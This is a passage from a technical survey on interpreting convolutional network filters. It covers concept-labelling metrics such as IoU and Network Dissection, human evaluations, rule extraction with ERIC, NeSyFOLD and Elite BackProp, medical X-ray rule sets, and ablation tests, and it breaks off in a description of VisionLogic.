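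$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|},$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the region of filter $k$ in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the region of concept $c$. The sums leave out images without any labels of the concept's type, such as material.

6. Give the filter the label of the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if this IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a filter's region covers 40 cells, the concept covers 60, and 25 cells belong to both. Together they cover 40 + 60 − 25 = 75 cells, so the IoU is 25/75, or 0.33. The table shows how the same filter's IoU could change at other activation thresholds.

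| Activation threshold | Filter's region | Overlap | IoU | Share of the region inside the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 50 | 50/110 = 0.45 | 50% |
| Medium | 40 | 25 | 25/75 = 0.33 | 63% |
| High | 10 | 10 | 10/60 = 0.17 | 100% |
| Very high | 2 | 2 | 2/60 = 0.03 | 100% |

With a cut-off of 0.04, the filter passes at every threshold except the highest. With a cut-off of 0.2, it also fails at the second highest, and with 0.5 it fails at every threshold. The IoU falls as the threshold rises, even though a larger share of the region lies inside the concept. A low IoU can therefore mean that the filter responds to something other than the concept, or to only a small part of the concept.

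The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, but well above chance. If the filter's region and the concept are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their area to reach it. If a concept covers 1% of all pixels and a filter's region is scattered at random, the expected IoU is only about 0.003. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports using the test to compare networks, but it doesn't show that any particular filter's label is reliable.

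### Labels that Network Dissection gets wrong

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a filter that responds to a real concept will score badly if nobody has annotated that concept. The filter may also get the nearest label in the collection. The program labelled one filter "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where a person had written "windows". Whether a filter detects crosswalks or any horizontal lines matters a great deal for a rule about street scenes.

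A filter that responds to several concepts can also pass, because the program keeps only the best label even if other concepts also score above the cut-off. In the GoogLeNet network, one filter responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets.

IoU favours large objects over small parts. On a 14 by 14 map of a 224-pixel image, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. For an animal's eye of 8 by 8 pixels, a filter that responds in exactly the right cell has an IoU of 64/256, or 0.25. For a sofa of 160 by 160 pixels, a region that is one cell too wide on every side has an IoU of 0.69.

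The IoU also has an upper limit, because the filter's region covers only about 0.5% of the collection. If a concept covers 20% of all pixels, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/20 = 0.025, however well the filter detects it. Any concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels fails automatically, which may well apply to some common colours.

The threshold for the top 0.5% of values can fail for filters trained with Elite BackProp, because they are sparse. Suppose a traffic-sign filter is active in one cell of a 7 by 7 map on a fifth of the images. Only 0.4% of its values are above zero, so the threshold is zero, and step 4, taken literally, marks every pixel in the collection. When sparse filters are tested after ReLU, marking only pixels with a value above zero avoids this problem.

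The number of unique detectors also depends on the number of filters. Bau and colleagues found many more unique detectors when they increased the filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 and removed the fully connected layers above it. Comparing layers by this count is therefore only fair when they have the same number of filters.

### Part interpretability

Zhang and colleagues adapted this test for animal parts. They calculate the IoU separately for each image and associate the filter with a part if it is above 0.2. $P_{f,k}$ is the share of images with part $k$ in which this happens, and the filter's part interpretability is the highest of these shares:

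$$P_f = \max_k P_{f,k}.$$

Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 0.2 isn't directly comparable to Bau's 0.04, although they call it much stricter. Bau's IoU covers the whole image collection, so a response in an image without the concept lowers it. Part interpretability considers only images that contain the part, so a head filter's score doesn't fall if the filter also responds to grass in images where no head is visible.

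The measure also doesn't penalise a filter for covering two parts at once. Suppose a cat's head takes up 30 cells and its torso 50, and a filter covers both completely. The IoU is 30/80 = 0.38 for the head and 50/80 = 0.63 for the torso. If this happens in every image, the filter gets a perfect score of 1, although it responds to the mixture of parts that the template method is meant to prevent.

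A precise filter can fail. For most of the animals, Zhang and colleagues merged the eyes, ears and nose into "head", so a filter that covers only the two eyes might have an IoU of 0.1 with the head and score zero. They recognise part of this problem, and explain that they set loose cut-offs because a filter's region may not match any named part.

### Location instability

Their other measure avoids regions altogether. It uses the distance between the filter's highest cell $\hat\mu$ and a marked point $p_k$, such as the centre of the head, as a fraction of the image diagonal:

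$$d_I(k) = \frac{\lVert p_k - p(\hat\mu)\rVert}{\sqrt{w^2+h^2}}, \qquad D_{f,k} = \sqrt{\operatorname{var}_I\, d_I(k)}.$$

Here $p(\hat\mu)$ is the place in the image that corresponds to the highest cell, and $w$ and $h$ are the image's width and height. The instability of a layer is the average of $D_{f,k}$ over its filters and the marked points.

A 224 by 224 pixel image has a diagonal of 317 pixels. If a filter's peak is 40 pixels from the head in half of the images and 60 pixels from it in the other half, the standard deviation of the distance is 10 pixels, and dividing by the diagonal gives an instability of 0.03. If the peak is on the head in half of the images and on a paw 120 pixels away in the rest, the standard deviation is 60 pixels and the instability is 0.19.

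This measure works for parts that have no name. A filter for the place where the tail joins the body can score well even though nobody has marked that place. The score also doesn't depend on how researchers estimate the size of the active region. Zhang and colleagues consider that dependence a major weakness of overlap scores.

However, this measure works only if the distance between two parts is roughly the same in every image. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a snake, whose head and tail move relative to each other. A filter that always finds the tail would look unstable if the marked point were the head. A filter that finds different parts could also look stable, because the measure ignores direction. On the ImageNet animals, the marked points were the head and the front legs. Two places that mirror each other across the line between these points are equally far from both. In a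 side view of a cat, one could be on the shoulder and the other on the grass in front of the animal.

When Zhang and colleagues tested networks that recognise several animals, they scored ordinary filters using whichever animal produced the lowest instability. This choice favours ordinary filters, so the advantage they report for their own filters in these networks is, if anything, an underestimate on this measure.

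### NeSyFOLD's automatic labels

Padalkar and colleagues use marked regions to name the filters in their rules instead of scoring them. Their images come from ADE20K, a collection in which people have assigned every pixel to an object. For each filter that appears in a rule, the program does the following:

1. Find the ten images with the largest feature maps, measured by the L2 norm.
2. Keep only the part of each image where the filter is active.
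3. For each object, calculate what share of the active region it covers.
4. Add up the shares over the ten images and rescale them so that all objects together have a score of 1.
5. Label the filter with the highest-scoring object and all others within a chosen margin of it.

If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the label "cabinets1_door1". The numbers in the label distinguish this filter from others labelled with the same concepts.

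Padalkar and colleagues call the score in step 3 an IoU, but they divide the overlap by the filter's region alone. In the example with 40, 60 and 25 cells, this gives 25/40 = 0.63 instead of 0.33. If the object covered 600 cells, the score would still be 0.63, while the real IoU would fall to 25/615 = 0.04. The score therefore favours anything that fills much of the image. If a filter detects small pictures on a wall and its region is slightly too wide, the region may cover more wall than picture, and the filter is then labelled "wall". This might partly explain the label "wall3_cabinet2" in their later work.

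The procedure also labels every filter, even one that responds to nothing in particular, because step 4 rescales the scores whatever their size. A long label is a sign that the filter has no clear meaning. For example, if six objects score between 0.14 and 0.18, all six will be in the label at a margin of 0.05.

To check the labels, Padalkar and colleagues looked at test images that the rules had classified correctly. For each filter that was on in the rule applied to an image, they judged by eye whether its label matched something visible in the active region. They did this for one room task and two road tasks, with and without Elite BackProp, at four margins from 0.05 to 0.2. With Elite BackProp, the labels matched more often on average and contained fewer objects.

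This appears to be the only direct evidence that Elite BackProp makes labels more accurate. It is better evidence than pictures of the top ten because it covers images that were not used in the labelling. But the researchers counted a label as correct if any one of its objects was visible, which is why wider margins did better. They also left out images that the rules had misclassified, where a filter is most likely to have responded to the wrong thing. The comparison uses only one training run per network.

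### Concepts that occur together

Marking objects pixel by pixel takes a lot of work, so some researchers use descriptions of whole images instead. In *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization* (2019), Guo, Anderson and colleagues (not the group behind PICNN) took phrases from descriptions of birds. For each phrase, they added up a filter's normalised activations over all images whose descriptions contained it, then multiplied the sum by a weight that is higher for rarer phrases.

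Suppose a filter has activations of 4, 4 and 1 on three birds. The first two have yellow heads and the third has a black head. The first and third have long beaks and the second has a short one. Before weighting, "yellow head" scores 8, "long beak" 5, "short beak" 4 and "black head" 1, so "yellow head" is the best label.

This works because the beaks vary independently of the heads. If both yellow-headed birds also had black wings, "black wings" would also score 8. Guo, Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives the same credit to every phrase that describes an image, even if the filter is active only on the head. They rely on the collection as a whole to separate the phrases, but it can't separate features that always occur on the same species.

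Marked regions solve this problem only when the two concepts are in different places. A filter that responds to wings won't overlap with heads. But if a filter's region lies on a white bathtub, it overlaps with "white", "bathtub" and the bathtub's material. The only way to choose between them is to look at images where they appear separately, such as pictures of green bathtubs and white refrigerators.

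### Scoring without an activation threshold

Gurkan, Arica and Yarman Vural (2025) object that Network Dissection's high threshold throws away most of a filter's response. They propose a simpler score, the filter's average value inside the concept's region, averaged over all images that contain the concept. They use it to rank the concepts for each filter and the filters for each concept, so they can link a filter to several concepts. This is more realistic for a mixed filter than a single label.

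The score also has a weakness, because it ignores a filter's values outside the concept's region. Suppose a head covers ten cells. A filter with the value 4 in two of them and zero everywhere else scores 0.8 for "head". A filter with the value 1 in every cell of every image scores 1.0 and ranks higher. When explaining a new image, Gurkan and colleagues count a link only if the concept and the filter are each near the top of the other's list. This removes some, but not all, of these false matches, since the ranking of filters still depends on the scale of their values.

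They report more concept detectors than Network Dissection found, but a higher count is not evidence that the labels are correct. Their vocabulary was also much smaller, at 200 concepts, because they kept only the objects in Broden and dropped small regions and rare objects. So a filter for wheels could at best get the label "car" or "bicycle".

### Images that don't contain the concept

A rule uses a filter's response to every new image, so the label has to hold for more than the strongest responses. To test this, the researcher needs one set of images with the concept and one without it. The hit rate is the share of the first set on which the filter fires, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the second set. A low hit rate suggests that the label is too broad, as when a filter labelled "wheel" responds only to wheels seen from the side. A high false-alarm rate suggests that the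 label is too narrow or wrong.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) reports such a test on 64 neurons in a dense layer near the end of a scene-recognition network. A dense-layer neuron combines information from the whole image and produces one number instead of a map, so the results don't necessarily apply to convolutional filters. The method can still be used on filters, because a filter's activation can also be summarised as one number per image.

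The researchers had already labelled the neurons automatically, using about two million possible concepts derived from Wikipedia. They then searched Google Images for each label and measured how often the neuron fired on pictures of that concept and on pictures of other concepts. The last three columns count a neuron as firing only if its activation exceeds the given share of its maximum. All figures are percentages.

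| Label | Fires at all, concept present | Fires at all, concept absent | Above 20% of maximum, absent | Above 40%, absent | Above 60%, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet | 84 | 33 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Building | 89 | 72 | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| Central reservation | 96 | 85 | 58 | 20 | 3 |
| Skyscraper | 99 | 55 | 22 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a large road) fired on 96% of pictures containing one, but also on 85% of pictures without one. Someone who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate how well the label describes what the neuron responds to.

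Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it must also reduce hits. The paper lists hit rates only for neurons that fire at all, so we can't tell whether the "central reservation" neuron still detects most central reservations at 60% of its maximum.

The researchers also misread the false-alarm rate. They write that if the "buffet" neuron exceeds 20% of its maximum, the detection is wrong in at most about 12% of cases. But 12% is the share of pictures without a buffet on which the neuron fires, which is not the same as the share of its detections that are wrong. Take 1,000 photographs, 20 of which show a buffet, and suppose the hit rate at this threshold is 80%. The neuron then fires correctly on 16 photographs and wrongly on about 121 of the other 980. So 88% of its detections are wrong. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of images with the concept, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm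 rate, the share of correct detections is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A rule about a rare object therefore needs a filter with a very low false-alarm rate.

To see whether the Google figures hold elsewhere, the researchers repeated the test on 1,050 images from ADE20K. People first added missing annotations, because a response to an unmarked buffet would count as a false alarm. At the 20% threshold, the false-alarm rate for "central reservation" was 58% in the Google test and 34% on ADE20K, but the rate was higher on ADE20K for "buffet" (26%, up from 12%) and "crosswalk" (16%, up from 7%). The ADE20K rate was significantly lower for 13 to 23 of the 33 labels, depending on the threshold.

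The researchers then combined the labels that had passed this test and found a highly significant fall overall. This result adds little, because they had selected those labels for having lower rates on ADE20K. The individual results show that the false-alarm rate on one image collection can greatly underestimate the rate on another.

The choice of pictures without the concept matters even more for filters trained with class labels. Suppose Elite BackProp produces a filter labelled "traffic sign" that is active mostly on highways. If the pictures without signs show forest roads, the filter will have few false alarms even if it responds to the road surface. A fair test would compare highways with signs and highways without them. Zhang and colleagues' test of single filters on birds and random images has this weakness, because a filter that responds to any part of a bird would pass.

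### Whether people accept the name

Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the labels from Network Dissection. They used a scene-recognition AlexNet for which earlier researchers had collected descriptions of the filters. Online raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The first column of the table counts the filters for which raters accepted the earlier description. For these filters, a second group judged the same descriptions, and raters also judged the labels from Network Dissection.

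| Layer | Filters with an accepted description | Second group accepts the description | Raters accept the Network Dissection label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the last layer, raters rejected almost three in ten of the automatic labels, even though the test included only filters that people could describe. The labels were worst in the first layer, which responds to simple patterns that Broden has few words for.

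Bau's study found 194 of 256 filters describable, whereas annotators in the 2016 study found nothing to name in 78% of cases, but the two studies used different networks and gave people different tasks. The 2016 annotators had to come up with a name themselves, separately for each class of object, while Bau's raters only had to accept or reject a phrase that someone else had suggested. Reading the word "lamp" may make it easier to see lamps in the patches, so yes-or-no questions probably overstate how clear a filter is. A stricter test would be to have several people name the filter independently and then compare the names.

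People can also agree on a wrong label. If all 15 patches show bathtubs, everyone will agree on "bathtub" without knowing that sinks come later in the ranking.

### Whether people can predict the response

A person who understands what a filter responds to should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski and colleagues tested this with feature maps from Inception V1, a network trained on ImageNet. In the main version, participants saw nine reference images that activate the feature map strongly and nine that activate it very little. They then had to choose which of two new photographs activates it more strongly. They also rated their confidence, and learned after each trial whether they were right.

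The reference images were either natural photographs or synthetic pictures optimised to activate the feature map. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline, but participants found the right answer more often with them (92% ± 2 points) than with the synthetic pictures (82% ± 4 points). Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing.

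Since guessing gives 50%, the scores overstate how often participants knew the answer. If they either knew it or guessed, 92% means they knew it in 84% of trials, and 82% means they knew it in 64%. A second experiment varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, the scores fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic pictures, or 46% and 30% after the same correction. One such image is therefore a poor guide to a filter's behaviour, although many publications show only one.

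The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23. People who knew about CNNs did no better than others. Feature maps that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret scored slightly higher than random ones, but the difference wasn't significant. With so few participants, a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

Borowski and colleagues wanted these scores to show how well people can do at best, so they chose new photographs that produced the strongest and weakest responses. The experiment didn't include images near the threshold between "on" and "off", which are the difficult cases in a set of rules.

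A filter for several concepts can also do well on this test. Hesse and colleagues' filter, for example, responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, but its response is still predictable. If five of the nine reference images show clocks and four show cauliflowers, a participant will probably choose a new picture of a cauliflower over a picture of a dog. Participants may also match colours or textures that they couldn't name, which may be one reason they did so well when the annotators of 2016 could name so little.

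To test a label, researchers could show participants the word "bathtub" instead of reference images. For class-selective filters, both new photographs should come from the same class. Otherwise a participant can choose the photograph of the highway over that of the forest road without knowing whether the filter responds to signs, lanes or something else.

### Which tests the trained filters have passed

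The table lists the most informative test of what the filters respond to that the earlier sections and this one describe for each method.

| Method | Test | Result | What the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp, fixed prior | Researchers looked at the top ten images | Some filters were easy to name | The other filters were unclear |
| Elite BackProp, top-K | Whether the label matched the active region in test images | Matched more often than with ordinary training | False alarms when the rules were wrong |
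| Templates | Part interpretability and location instability | Both better than in ordinary networks | Two adjacent parts in one filter |
| Class-specific gate | IoU with the whole animal | Rose from 0.38 to 0.47 for cats | Filters for whole animals instead of parts |
| Concept Group Learning | Network Dissection | 3% to 42% more unique detectors | Several concepts per filter |
| Compositional network | How the active region is spread over marked parts | More consistent than in ordinary networks | Confusion between parts of different animals |
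| Concept whitening | Top images, and similarity between concepts | Airplane axis showed airplanes in a late layer | Another feature that usually accompanies the concept |
| Guided concept learning | Whether the region matched the phrase in the top ten images | 84% matched | Other causes of weaker responses |

Nobody seems to have given people the prediction test for filters from any of these methods. Elite BackProp also seems to have no published IoU scores, or figures for how often its labelled filters fire when the concept is absent. Padalkar and colleagues did have the trained networks and annotated images needed to compute the IoU scores.

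The second gap would be fairly easy to fill. ADE20K contains annotated images of every kind of room and road used in Padalkar and colleagues' labelling experiments. Using the same threshold as in the rules, they could count how often a filter labelled "bed" is on in bedrooms with and without a visible bed. The main obstacle is that ADE20K has only a few images of some scenes, and bedrooms without a visible bed are rare.

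## Checking what a filter contributes to the decision

A filter labelled "bed" may respond only to beds, while the network recognises bedrooms by something else, such as curtains. To find out whether the filter matters, researchers switch it off, alter the image and see how the filter and the network's answer change, or extract rules that imitate the network and check whether the filter appears in them. These tests can disagree because the rules only have to predict the network's answers and may reach them in a different way.

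### From on-off filters to rules

ERIC, the system of Townsend and colleagues, counts a filter as on when its activation is above its average, then builds a decision tree that predicts the network's output from which filters are on. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, and ERIC merges rules where possible. For example, $A \wedge B \rightarrow C$ and $A \wedge \neg B \rightarrow C$ become $A \rightarrow C$. Only the filters that remain in the rules need labels.

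The program uses the Gini index to choose each question in the tree. For a group of images in which the network gives answer $c$ to a share $p_c$, the index is $1-\sum_c p_c^2$. It is 0 if all the answers are the same and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two. The program picks the filter whose "on" and "off" groups have the lowest average index, weighted by group size. It uses only the on-off values and the answers, so whether a person could name the filter doesn't affect the choice.

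Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on ten tasks, each using three of five kinds of road. With trees up to five questions deep, the rules were on average 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the network on the test images. The gap ranged from 0.1 points (desert roads, forest roads and highways) to 21.3 points (driveways, forest roads and streets). They also tried extracting rules for several layers at once, but accuracy fell with each added layer and the rule sets grew exponentially.

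One of the 25 rules for desert roads, forest roads and streets is $LW \wedge \neg SG \rightarrow \text{street}$, which means that an image shows a street if filter LW is on and filter SG is off. With the filters' labels filled in, the rule becomes "If there is a crowd and no grass, the image shows a street." This isn't true in general, but it works for a network trained only on deserts, forests and streets. The network and the rule both misclassified one test image, a forest road with people and no grass, as a street. A shared mistake like this is better evidence for the rule than a shared correct answer, since any two accurate classifiers agree on most images.

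Under another rule, an image shows a desert road if a grass filter is on and three tree filters are off. The researchers labelled the third tree filter "TreesMisc" as a placeholder. The images that activated it most strongly had little in common except something in the centre, such as cars, a lake or planks of wood, so the labelled rule is easier to understand than the filter itself.

### NeSyFOLD with and without Elite BackProp

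NeSyFOLD, from Padalkar and colleagues, also starts with on-off filters, but it replaces the decision tree with a program that learns rules with exceptions, like "a bird flies unless it is a penguin". The program first looks for conditions that cover many images of a class and few other images. It then swaps the roles of these two groups to learn exceptions for the images that the rule wrongly covers, and exceptions to those exceptions if necessary. The finished rules are in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies gives the answer. For any image, a logic solver can list the conditions that led to the answer.

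Padalkar and colleagues extracted rules from ordinary networks, then trained the same networks further with Elite BackProp and extracted rules again. The table gives averages over five runs for the seven tasks on which they later compared their training strategies. Accuracy and fidelity are percentages, and size is the total number of conditions.

| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy, ordinary | Rule accuracy, Elite BackProp | Fidelity, ordinary | Fidelity, Elite BackProp | Size, ordinary | Size, Elite BackProp |
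|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 28 | 12 |
| 3 rooms | 94 | 84 | 86 | 85 | 87 | 49 | 16 |
| 5 rooms | 85 | 64 | 67 | 67 | 70 | 131 | 30 |
| 10 rooms | 70 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 49 | 131 | 65 |
| Roads A | 96 | 92 | 91 | 94 | 92 | 26 | 7 |
| Roads B | 89 | 79 | 78 | 83 | 82 | 60 | 23 |
| 43 signs | 98 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 418 | 99 |
| Mean | 90 | 75 | 78 | 78 | 80 | 120 | 36 |

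The main effect is to make the rule sets smaller. The average rule set shrank by 70%, and the number of different filters in it fell from 63 to 20. Accuracy changed by at most three points, except on traffic signs, where it rose by ten points but varied by 13 between runs. In a longer preprint, Padalkar and colleagues report the same pattern for eight more combinations of roads, where the rule sets shrank by 41% to 73% and accuracy changed by −1 to +2 points.

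The penalised networks had 50 more epochs of training than the ordinary ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. But in 2021, Kasioumis and colleagues trained all networks for the same number of epochs and also found that Elite BackProp led to far fewer atoms. The extra training is therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

The comparison with ERIC is less fair, because the two systems used different networks. On roads B, NeSyFOLD's rules for the ordinary network were 79% accurate and ERIC's were 75%. NeSyFOLD's network was also more accurate, at 89% compared with 83.6%, so its rules lost slightly more accuracy relative to the network than ERIC's did. In two of the eight additional road combinations, ERIC's rules were more accurate, by three and five points. NeSyFOLD's clear advantage is its shorter rule sets.

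The preprint also contains labelled rule sets from single runs. For the three-room task, the ordinary network needed 26 rules, 14 of which define exceptions. After Elite BackProp, nine rules with eight filters were enough. Most of these rules are easy to accept, such as those that identify a bedroom by a bed, or a bathroom by a sink and toilet. But two rules classify the room as a bathroom if a filter labelled "wall" is on. Kitchens and bedrooms have walls too, so a filter that detected walls in general would not help to identify a bathroom. These two filters must respond to something more specific than the label indicates, perhaps tiles.

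The rules for two rooms contain an even stranger exception, which applies when the filter "wall3" is on and "wall2" is off. If both labels were accurate, the room would have a wall and also have no wall. The rule can work only because the two filters respond to different things.

### High fidelity with a filter that nobody can name

Neither fidelity nor a short rule set is evidence of meaning. Suppose, for example, that a network classifies 100 images as kitchens and 100 as bedrooms, and the tree can use either of two filters. Filter Q responds to cabinets. Filter P responds to pale edges in some images, bright spots in others and dark corners in the rest, and nobody can think of a name for what it detects.

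| Filter | On in "kitchen" images | On in "bedroom" images | Average Gini index | Fidelity of a rule with this filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 96 | 3 | 0.07 | 96.5% |
| Q | 85 | 5 | 0.18 | 90% |

The tree splits on P because P has the lower Gini index. The resulting rules classify an image as a kitchen if P is on and as a bedroom otherwise. They match the network's output on 193 of the 200 images, but a person who reads them learns nothing about kitchens. The rule with Q would be more informative, but its fidelity is lower.

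Greater sparsity would not make P easier to name either, even if training deactivated every other filter. Sparsity and rule counts are useful for measuring how many filters a user has to understand, but they don't measure whether anyone can understand them.

### Rules from chest X-rays

In medicine, a rule that uses a meaningless or irrelevant filter can be dangerous. In *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) trained VGG-16 networks with Elite BackProp to recognise COVID-19 and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They then used ERIC to extract rules with at most three conditions.

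For COVID-19, the rules and the networks were both 98.6% accurate on average and agreed on 99.7% of the images. Most of this agreement follows from their high accuracy alone, since two classifiers that are each right 98.6% of the time would agree on about 97.2% of images even if their mistakes were unrelated.

One of the COVID-19 rule sets first checked a filter called MC and, if it was on, classified the X-ray as healthy regardless of how the lungs looked. The researchers compared the X-rays that activated MC most and least. Those with the highest activations were sharp, with a black background, and those with the lowest were greyish. Greyness is not a symptom of COVID-19, but the healthy and COVID-19 images came from different collections, which probably differed in image quality. The rules exposed this shortcut, which was not apparent from the network's accuracy.

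The rules don't prove that the network itself relied on MC. Ngan and colleagues sorted the filters by the part of the chest they responded to, and MC fell into a group with no clear region. Switching off this whole group hardly affected the accuracy of the COVID-19 networks, so they didn't need MC. They may still have detected greyness with other filters. Their accuracy doesn't show whether they did, because the validation images came from the same two collections, where greyness is just as good a clue.

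In the follow-up study *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) asked a medical professional to review the extracted rules. Their rule set for pleural effusion used five filters. Two responded to the right collarbone, which is far from where the fluid usually collects, and one had no recognisable meaning. The researchers replaced these three with two filters for the areas where blood vessels and airways enter the lungs. In a further version, they also replaced the filter that responded to the outline of the heart.

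| Rule set | Effusions found | Healthy images recognised | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As extracted | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Three filters replaced | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Heart filter exchanged as well | 92.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |

Fidelity fell by little more than one percentage point. (The percentages fit multiples of 1/200 and 1/400, which suggests that the researchers measured them on the 400 training images instead of the 80 validation images. The difference between the first two rule sets would then be five images.)

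The three rule sets use different filters but reproduce the network's answers almost equally well, so they can't all describe how the network reaches those answers. A doctor could reasonably prefer to use the edited rules instead of the network, but editing the rules does not change the network, which may still use the collarbone filters.

Ngan and colleagues also built a rule set entirely from filters they couldn't interpret, and it found only 48.5% of the effusions. They chose filters that matched a marked region in at most five images, which may have favoured filters that hardly respond to anything, so the result doesn't show that uninterpretable filters are generally too useless to do harm. The uninterpretable filter in the original rule set had been useful enough to be included in the tree.

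### Switching off one filter

Ablation, or switching a filter off, tests the network directly. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used it to measure how far the score for the correct class fell. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, measured the fall in accuracy instead, which they call the classification accuracy reduction, or CAR. They calculate it for all images together and separately for each class $c$:

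$$\mathrm{CAR}^c(i) = \text{accuracy on class } c \text{ with filter } i \;-\; \text{accuracy on class } c \text{ without it}.$$

A positive value means the network recognises the class less well without the filter, and a negative value means it recognises the class better. Separate values for each class matter when there are many classes. If switching off a filter cuts the accuracy on banjos from 80% to 60% and changes nothing else, the average accuracy over 1,000 equally common classes falls by only 0.02 percentage points.

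Abbasi-Asl and Yu applied the test to the fifth layer of AlexNet. For each filter, they compared the classes most affected with the image patches that activated the filter most. One filter responded to smooth curves, and the classes that depended on it included arch bridges and soup bowls. Another mattered most for long objects, such as oboes and banjos. The two kinds of evidence show the same pattern, which is more convincing than either alone.

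The examples cover only three filters, all among the most important in the layer. The class values may also be noisy. If they come from ImageNet's usual validation set, each class has 50 images, so a single image changes its accuracy by two percentage points. When 1,000 classes are ranked by such values, some will come near the top by chance.

A large drop for a class is strong evidence that the network uses the filter to recognise that class. It doesn't show what the filter responds to, because a filter for the strings of a banjo and a filter for the hands holding it could produce the same drop.

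Setting a filter to zero can also hurt the network's performance for reasons unrelated to what the filter detects. If a filter's activation normally lies between 2 and 4, the later layers have never received a zero from it and may respond erratically. Replacing the filter's activation map with its average over many images is then a gentler test. Zeroing is less of a problem for sparse filters, which are at or near zero on most images.

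### How other filters hide a filter's role

A filter can contribute to the decision even when removing it causes a drop of zero. Suppose two filters both respond to trees, and each adds 3 points to the score for "forest road". The score for "street" is 2. If either filter is removed, "forest road" still has 3 points, so the decision doesn't change.

| Switched off | Score for "forest road" | Score for "street" | Answer |
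|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 2 | Forest road |
| First tree filter | 3 | 2 | Forest road |
| Second tree filter | 3 | 2 | Forest road |
| Both | 0 | 2 | Street |

Each filter alone has a CAR of zero for this image, although the answer depends entirely on the two together. The score shows the fall from 6 to 3, which the accuracy does not, but even the score can fail to show a filter's role if a later layer compensates for its removal.

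Pruning experiments suggest that such duplicates are common. Abbasi-Asl and Yu repeatedly removed the filter with the lowest CAR from AlexNet's second layer. They could remove 102 of the 256 filters before accuracy fell from 57% to 54%. They had also sorted the filters by eye into 30 groups with similar patterns, and pruning tended to leave at least one filter in each group. One would expect this if similar filters can substitute for each other, since removing one makes the other harder to replace. Of the first 20 filters removed, 14 responded to colour, which suggests that AlexNet depends more on shape than on colour.

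The chest X-ray networks also had a lot of spare capacity, since Ngan and colleagues could switch off 60% to 70% of the filters at random without losing accuracy. When they switched off whole groups of filters in the networks for pleural effusion, accuracy fell to the level of guessing only if they switched off both the filters for the centre of the chest and those for the area where the heart meets the diaphragm. Switching off either group alone reduced accuracy much less.

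But those two groups alone were not enough for accurate answers, whereas the filters for the centre of the chest and the lung areas gave very accurate answers without any others. Switching filters off and keeping only a few therefore measure different things, and a thorough test does both.

Switching off Elite BackProp filters one at a time can hide a filter's role, especially if training leaves many duplicates of it. With the uniform prior for roads, this test could make nearly all the filters look unimportant. It should be more informative when each class has a small elite, but there seem to be no published results for this.

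### Removing or adding the concept

Ablation tests whether the network's answer depends on a filter. To test whether the answer depends on the concept in the filter's label, the researcher has to change the image. The simplest way is to cover the bathtub in a picture of a bathroom, then check whether the "bathtub" filter turns off and whether the network still answers "bathroom".

| "Bathtub" filter | Answer | What this suggests |
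|---|---|---|
| Turns off | Changes | The bathtub affects both, possibly through this filter |
| Turns off | Stays the same | The filter responds to the bathtub, but the network has enough other evidence |
| Stays on | Changes | The bathtub matters through other filters, and this label is wrong or incomplete |
| Stays on | Stays the same | The filter is responding to something else |

Even the first result doesn't show whether the filter caused the change in the answer, since covering the bathtub also affects other filters. To find out, the researcher can cover the bathtub but hold the filter at its original value. Suppose the score for "bathroom" is 10 and falls to 4 when the bathtub is covered. If it falls only to 9 with the filter held, the filter accounts for five of the six lost points, but if it falls to 5, the filter accounts for one.

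The cover can cause changes too, because a grey rectangle or a patch of noise is unusual in a bathroom. Covering an equally large piece of wall is a useful control. Another useful test works in the other direction, by pasting a bathtub into a picture of a bedroom. If the filter turns on and the score for "bathroom" rises, the tiles that usually surround a bathtub can't be the reason. The same approach can separate concepts that nearly always occur together, such as the red legs and white patches that one of Wickramanayake and colleagues' filters mixed up. Covering only the white patch would show which of the two the filter depends on.

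### VisionLogic's checks on its own conditions

Geng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, built such tests into a rule-extraction system called VisionLogic. It uses the numbers that enter a network's final layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, each of these is the average of one filter's feature map, and it becomes a condition that is on above a certain threshold. To find out what a condition responds to, VisionLogic takes an image in which it is on and does the following:

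1. Fill a box in the image with random noise, and look for the smallest box that turns the condition off.
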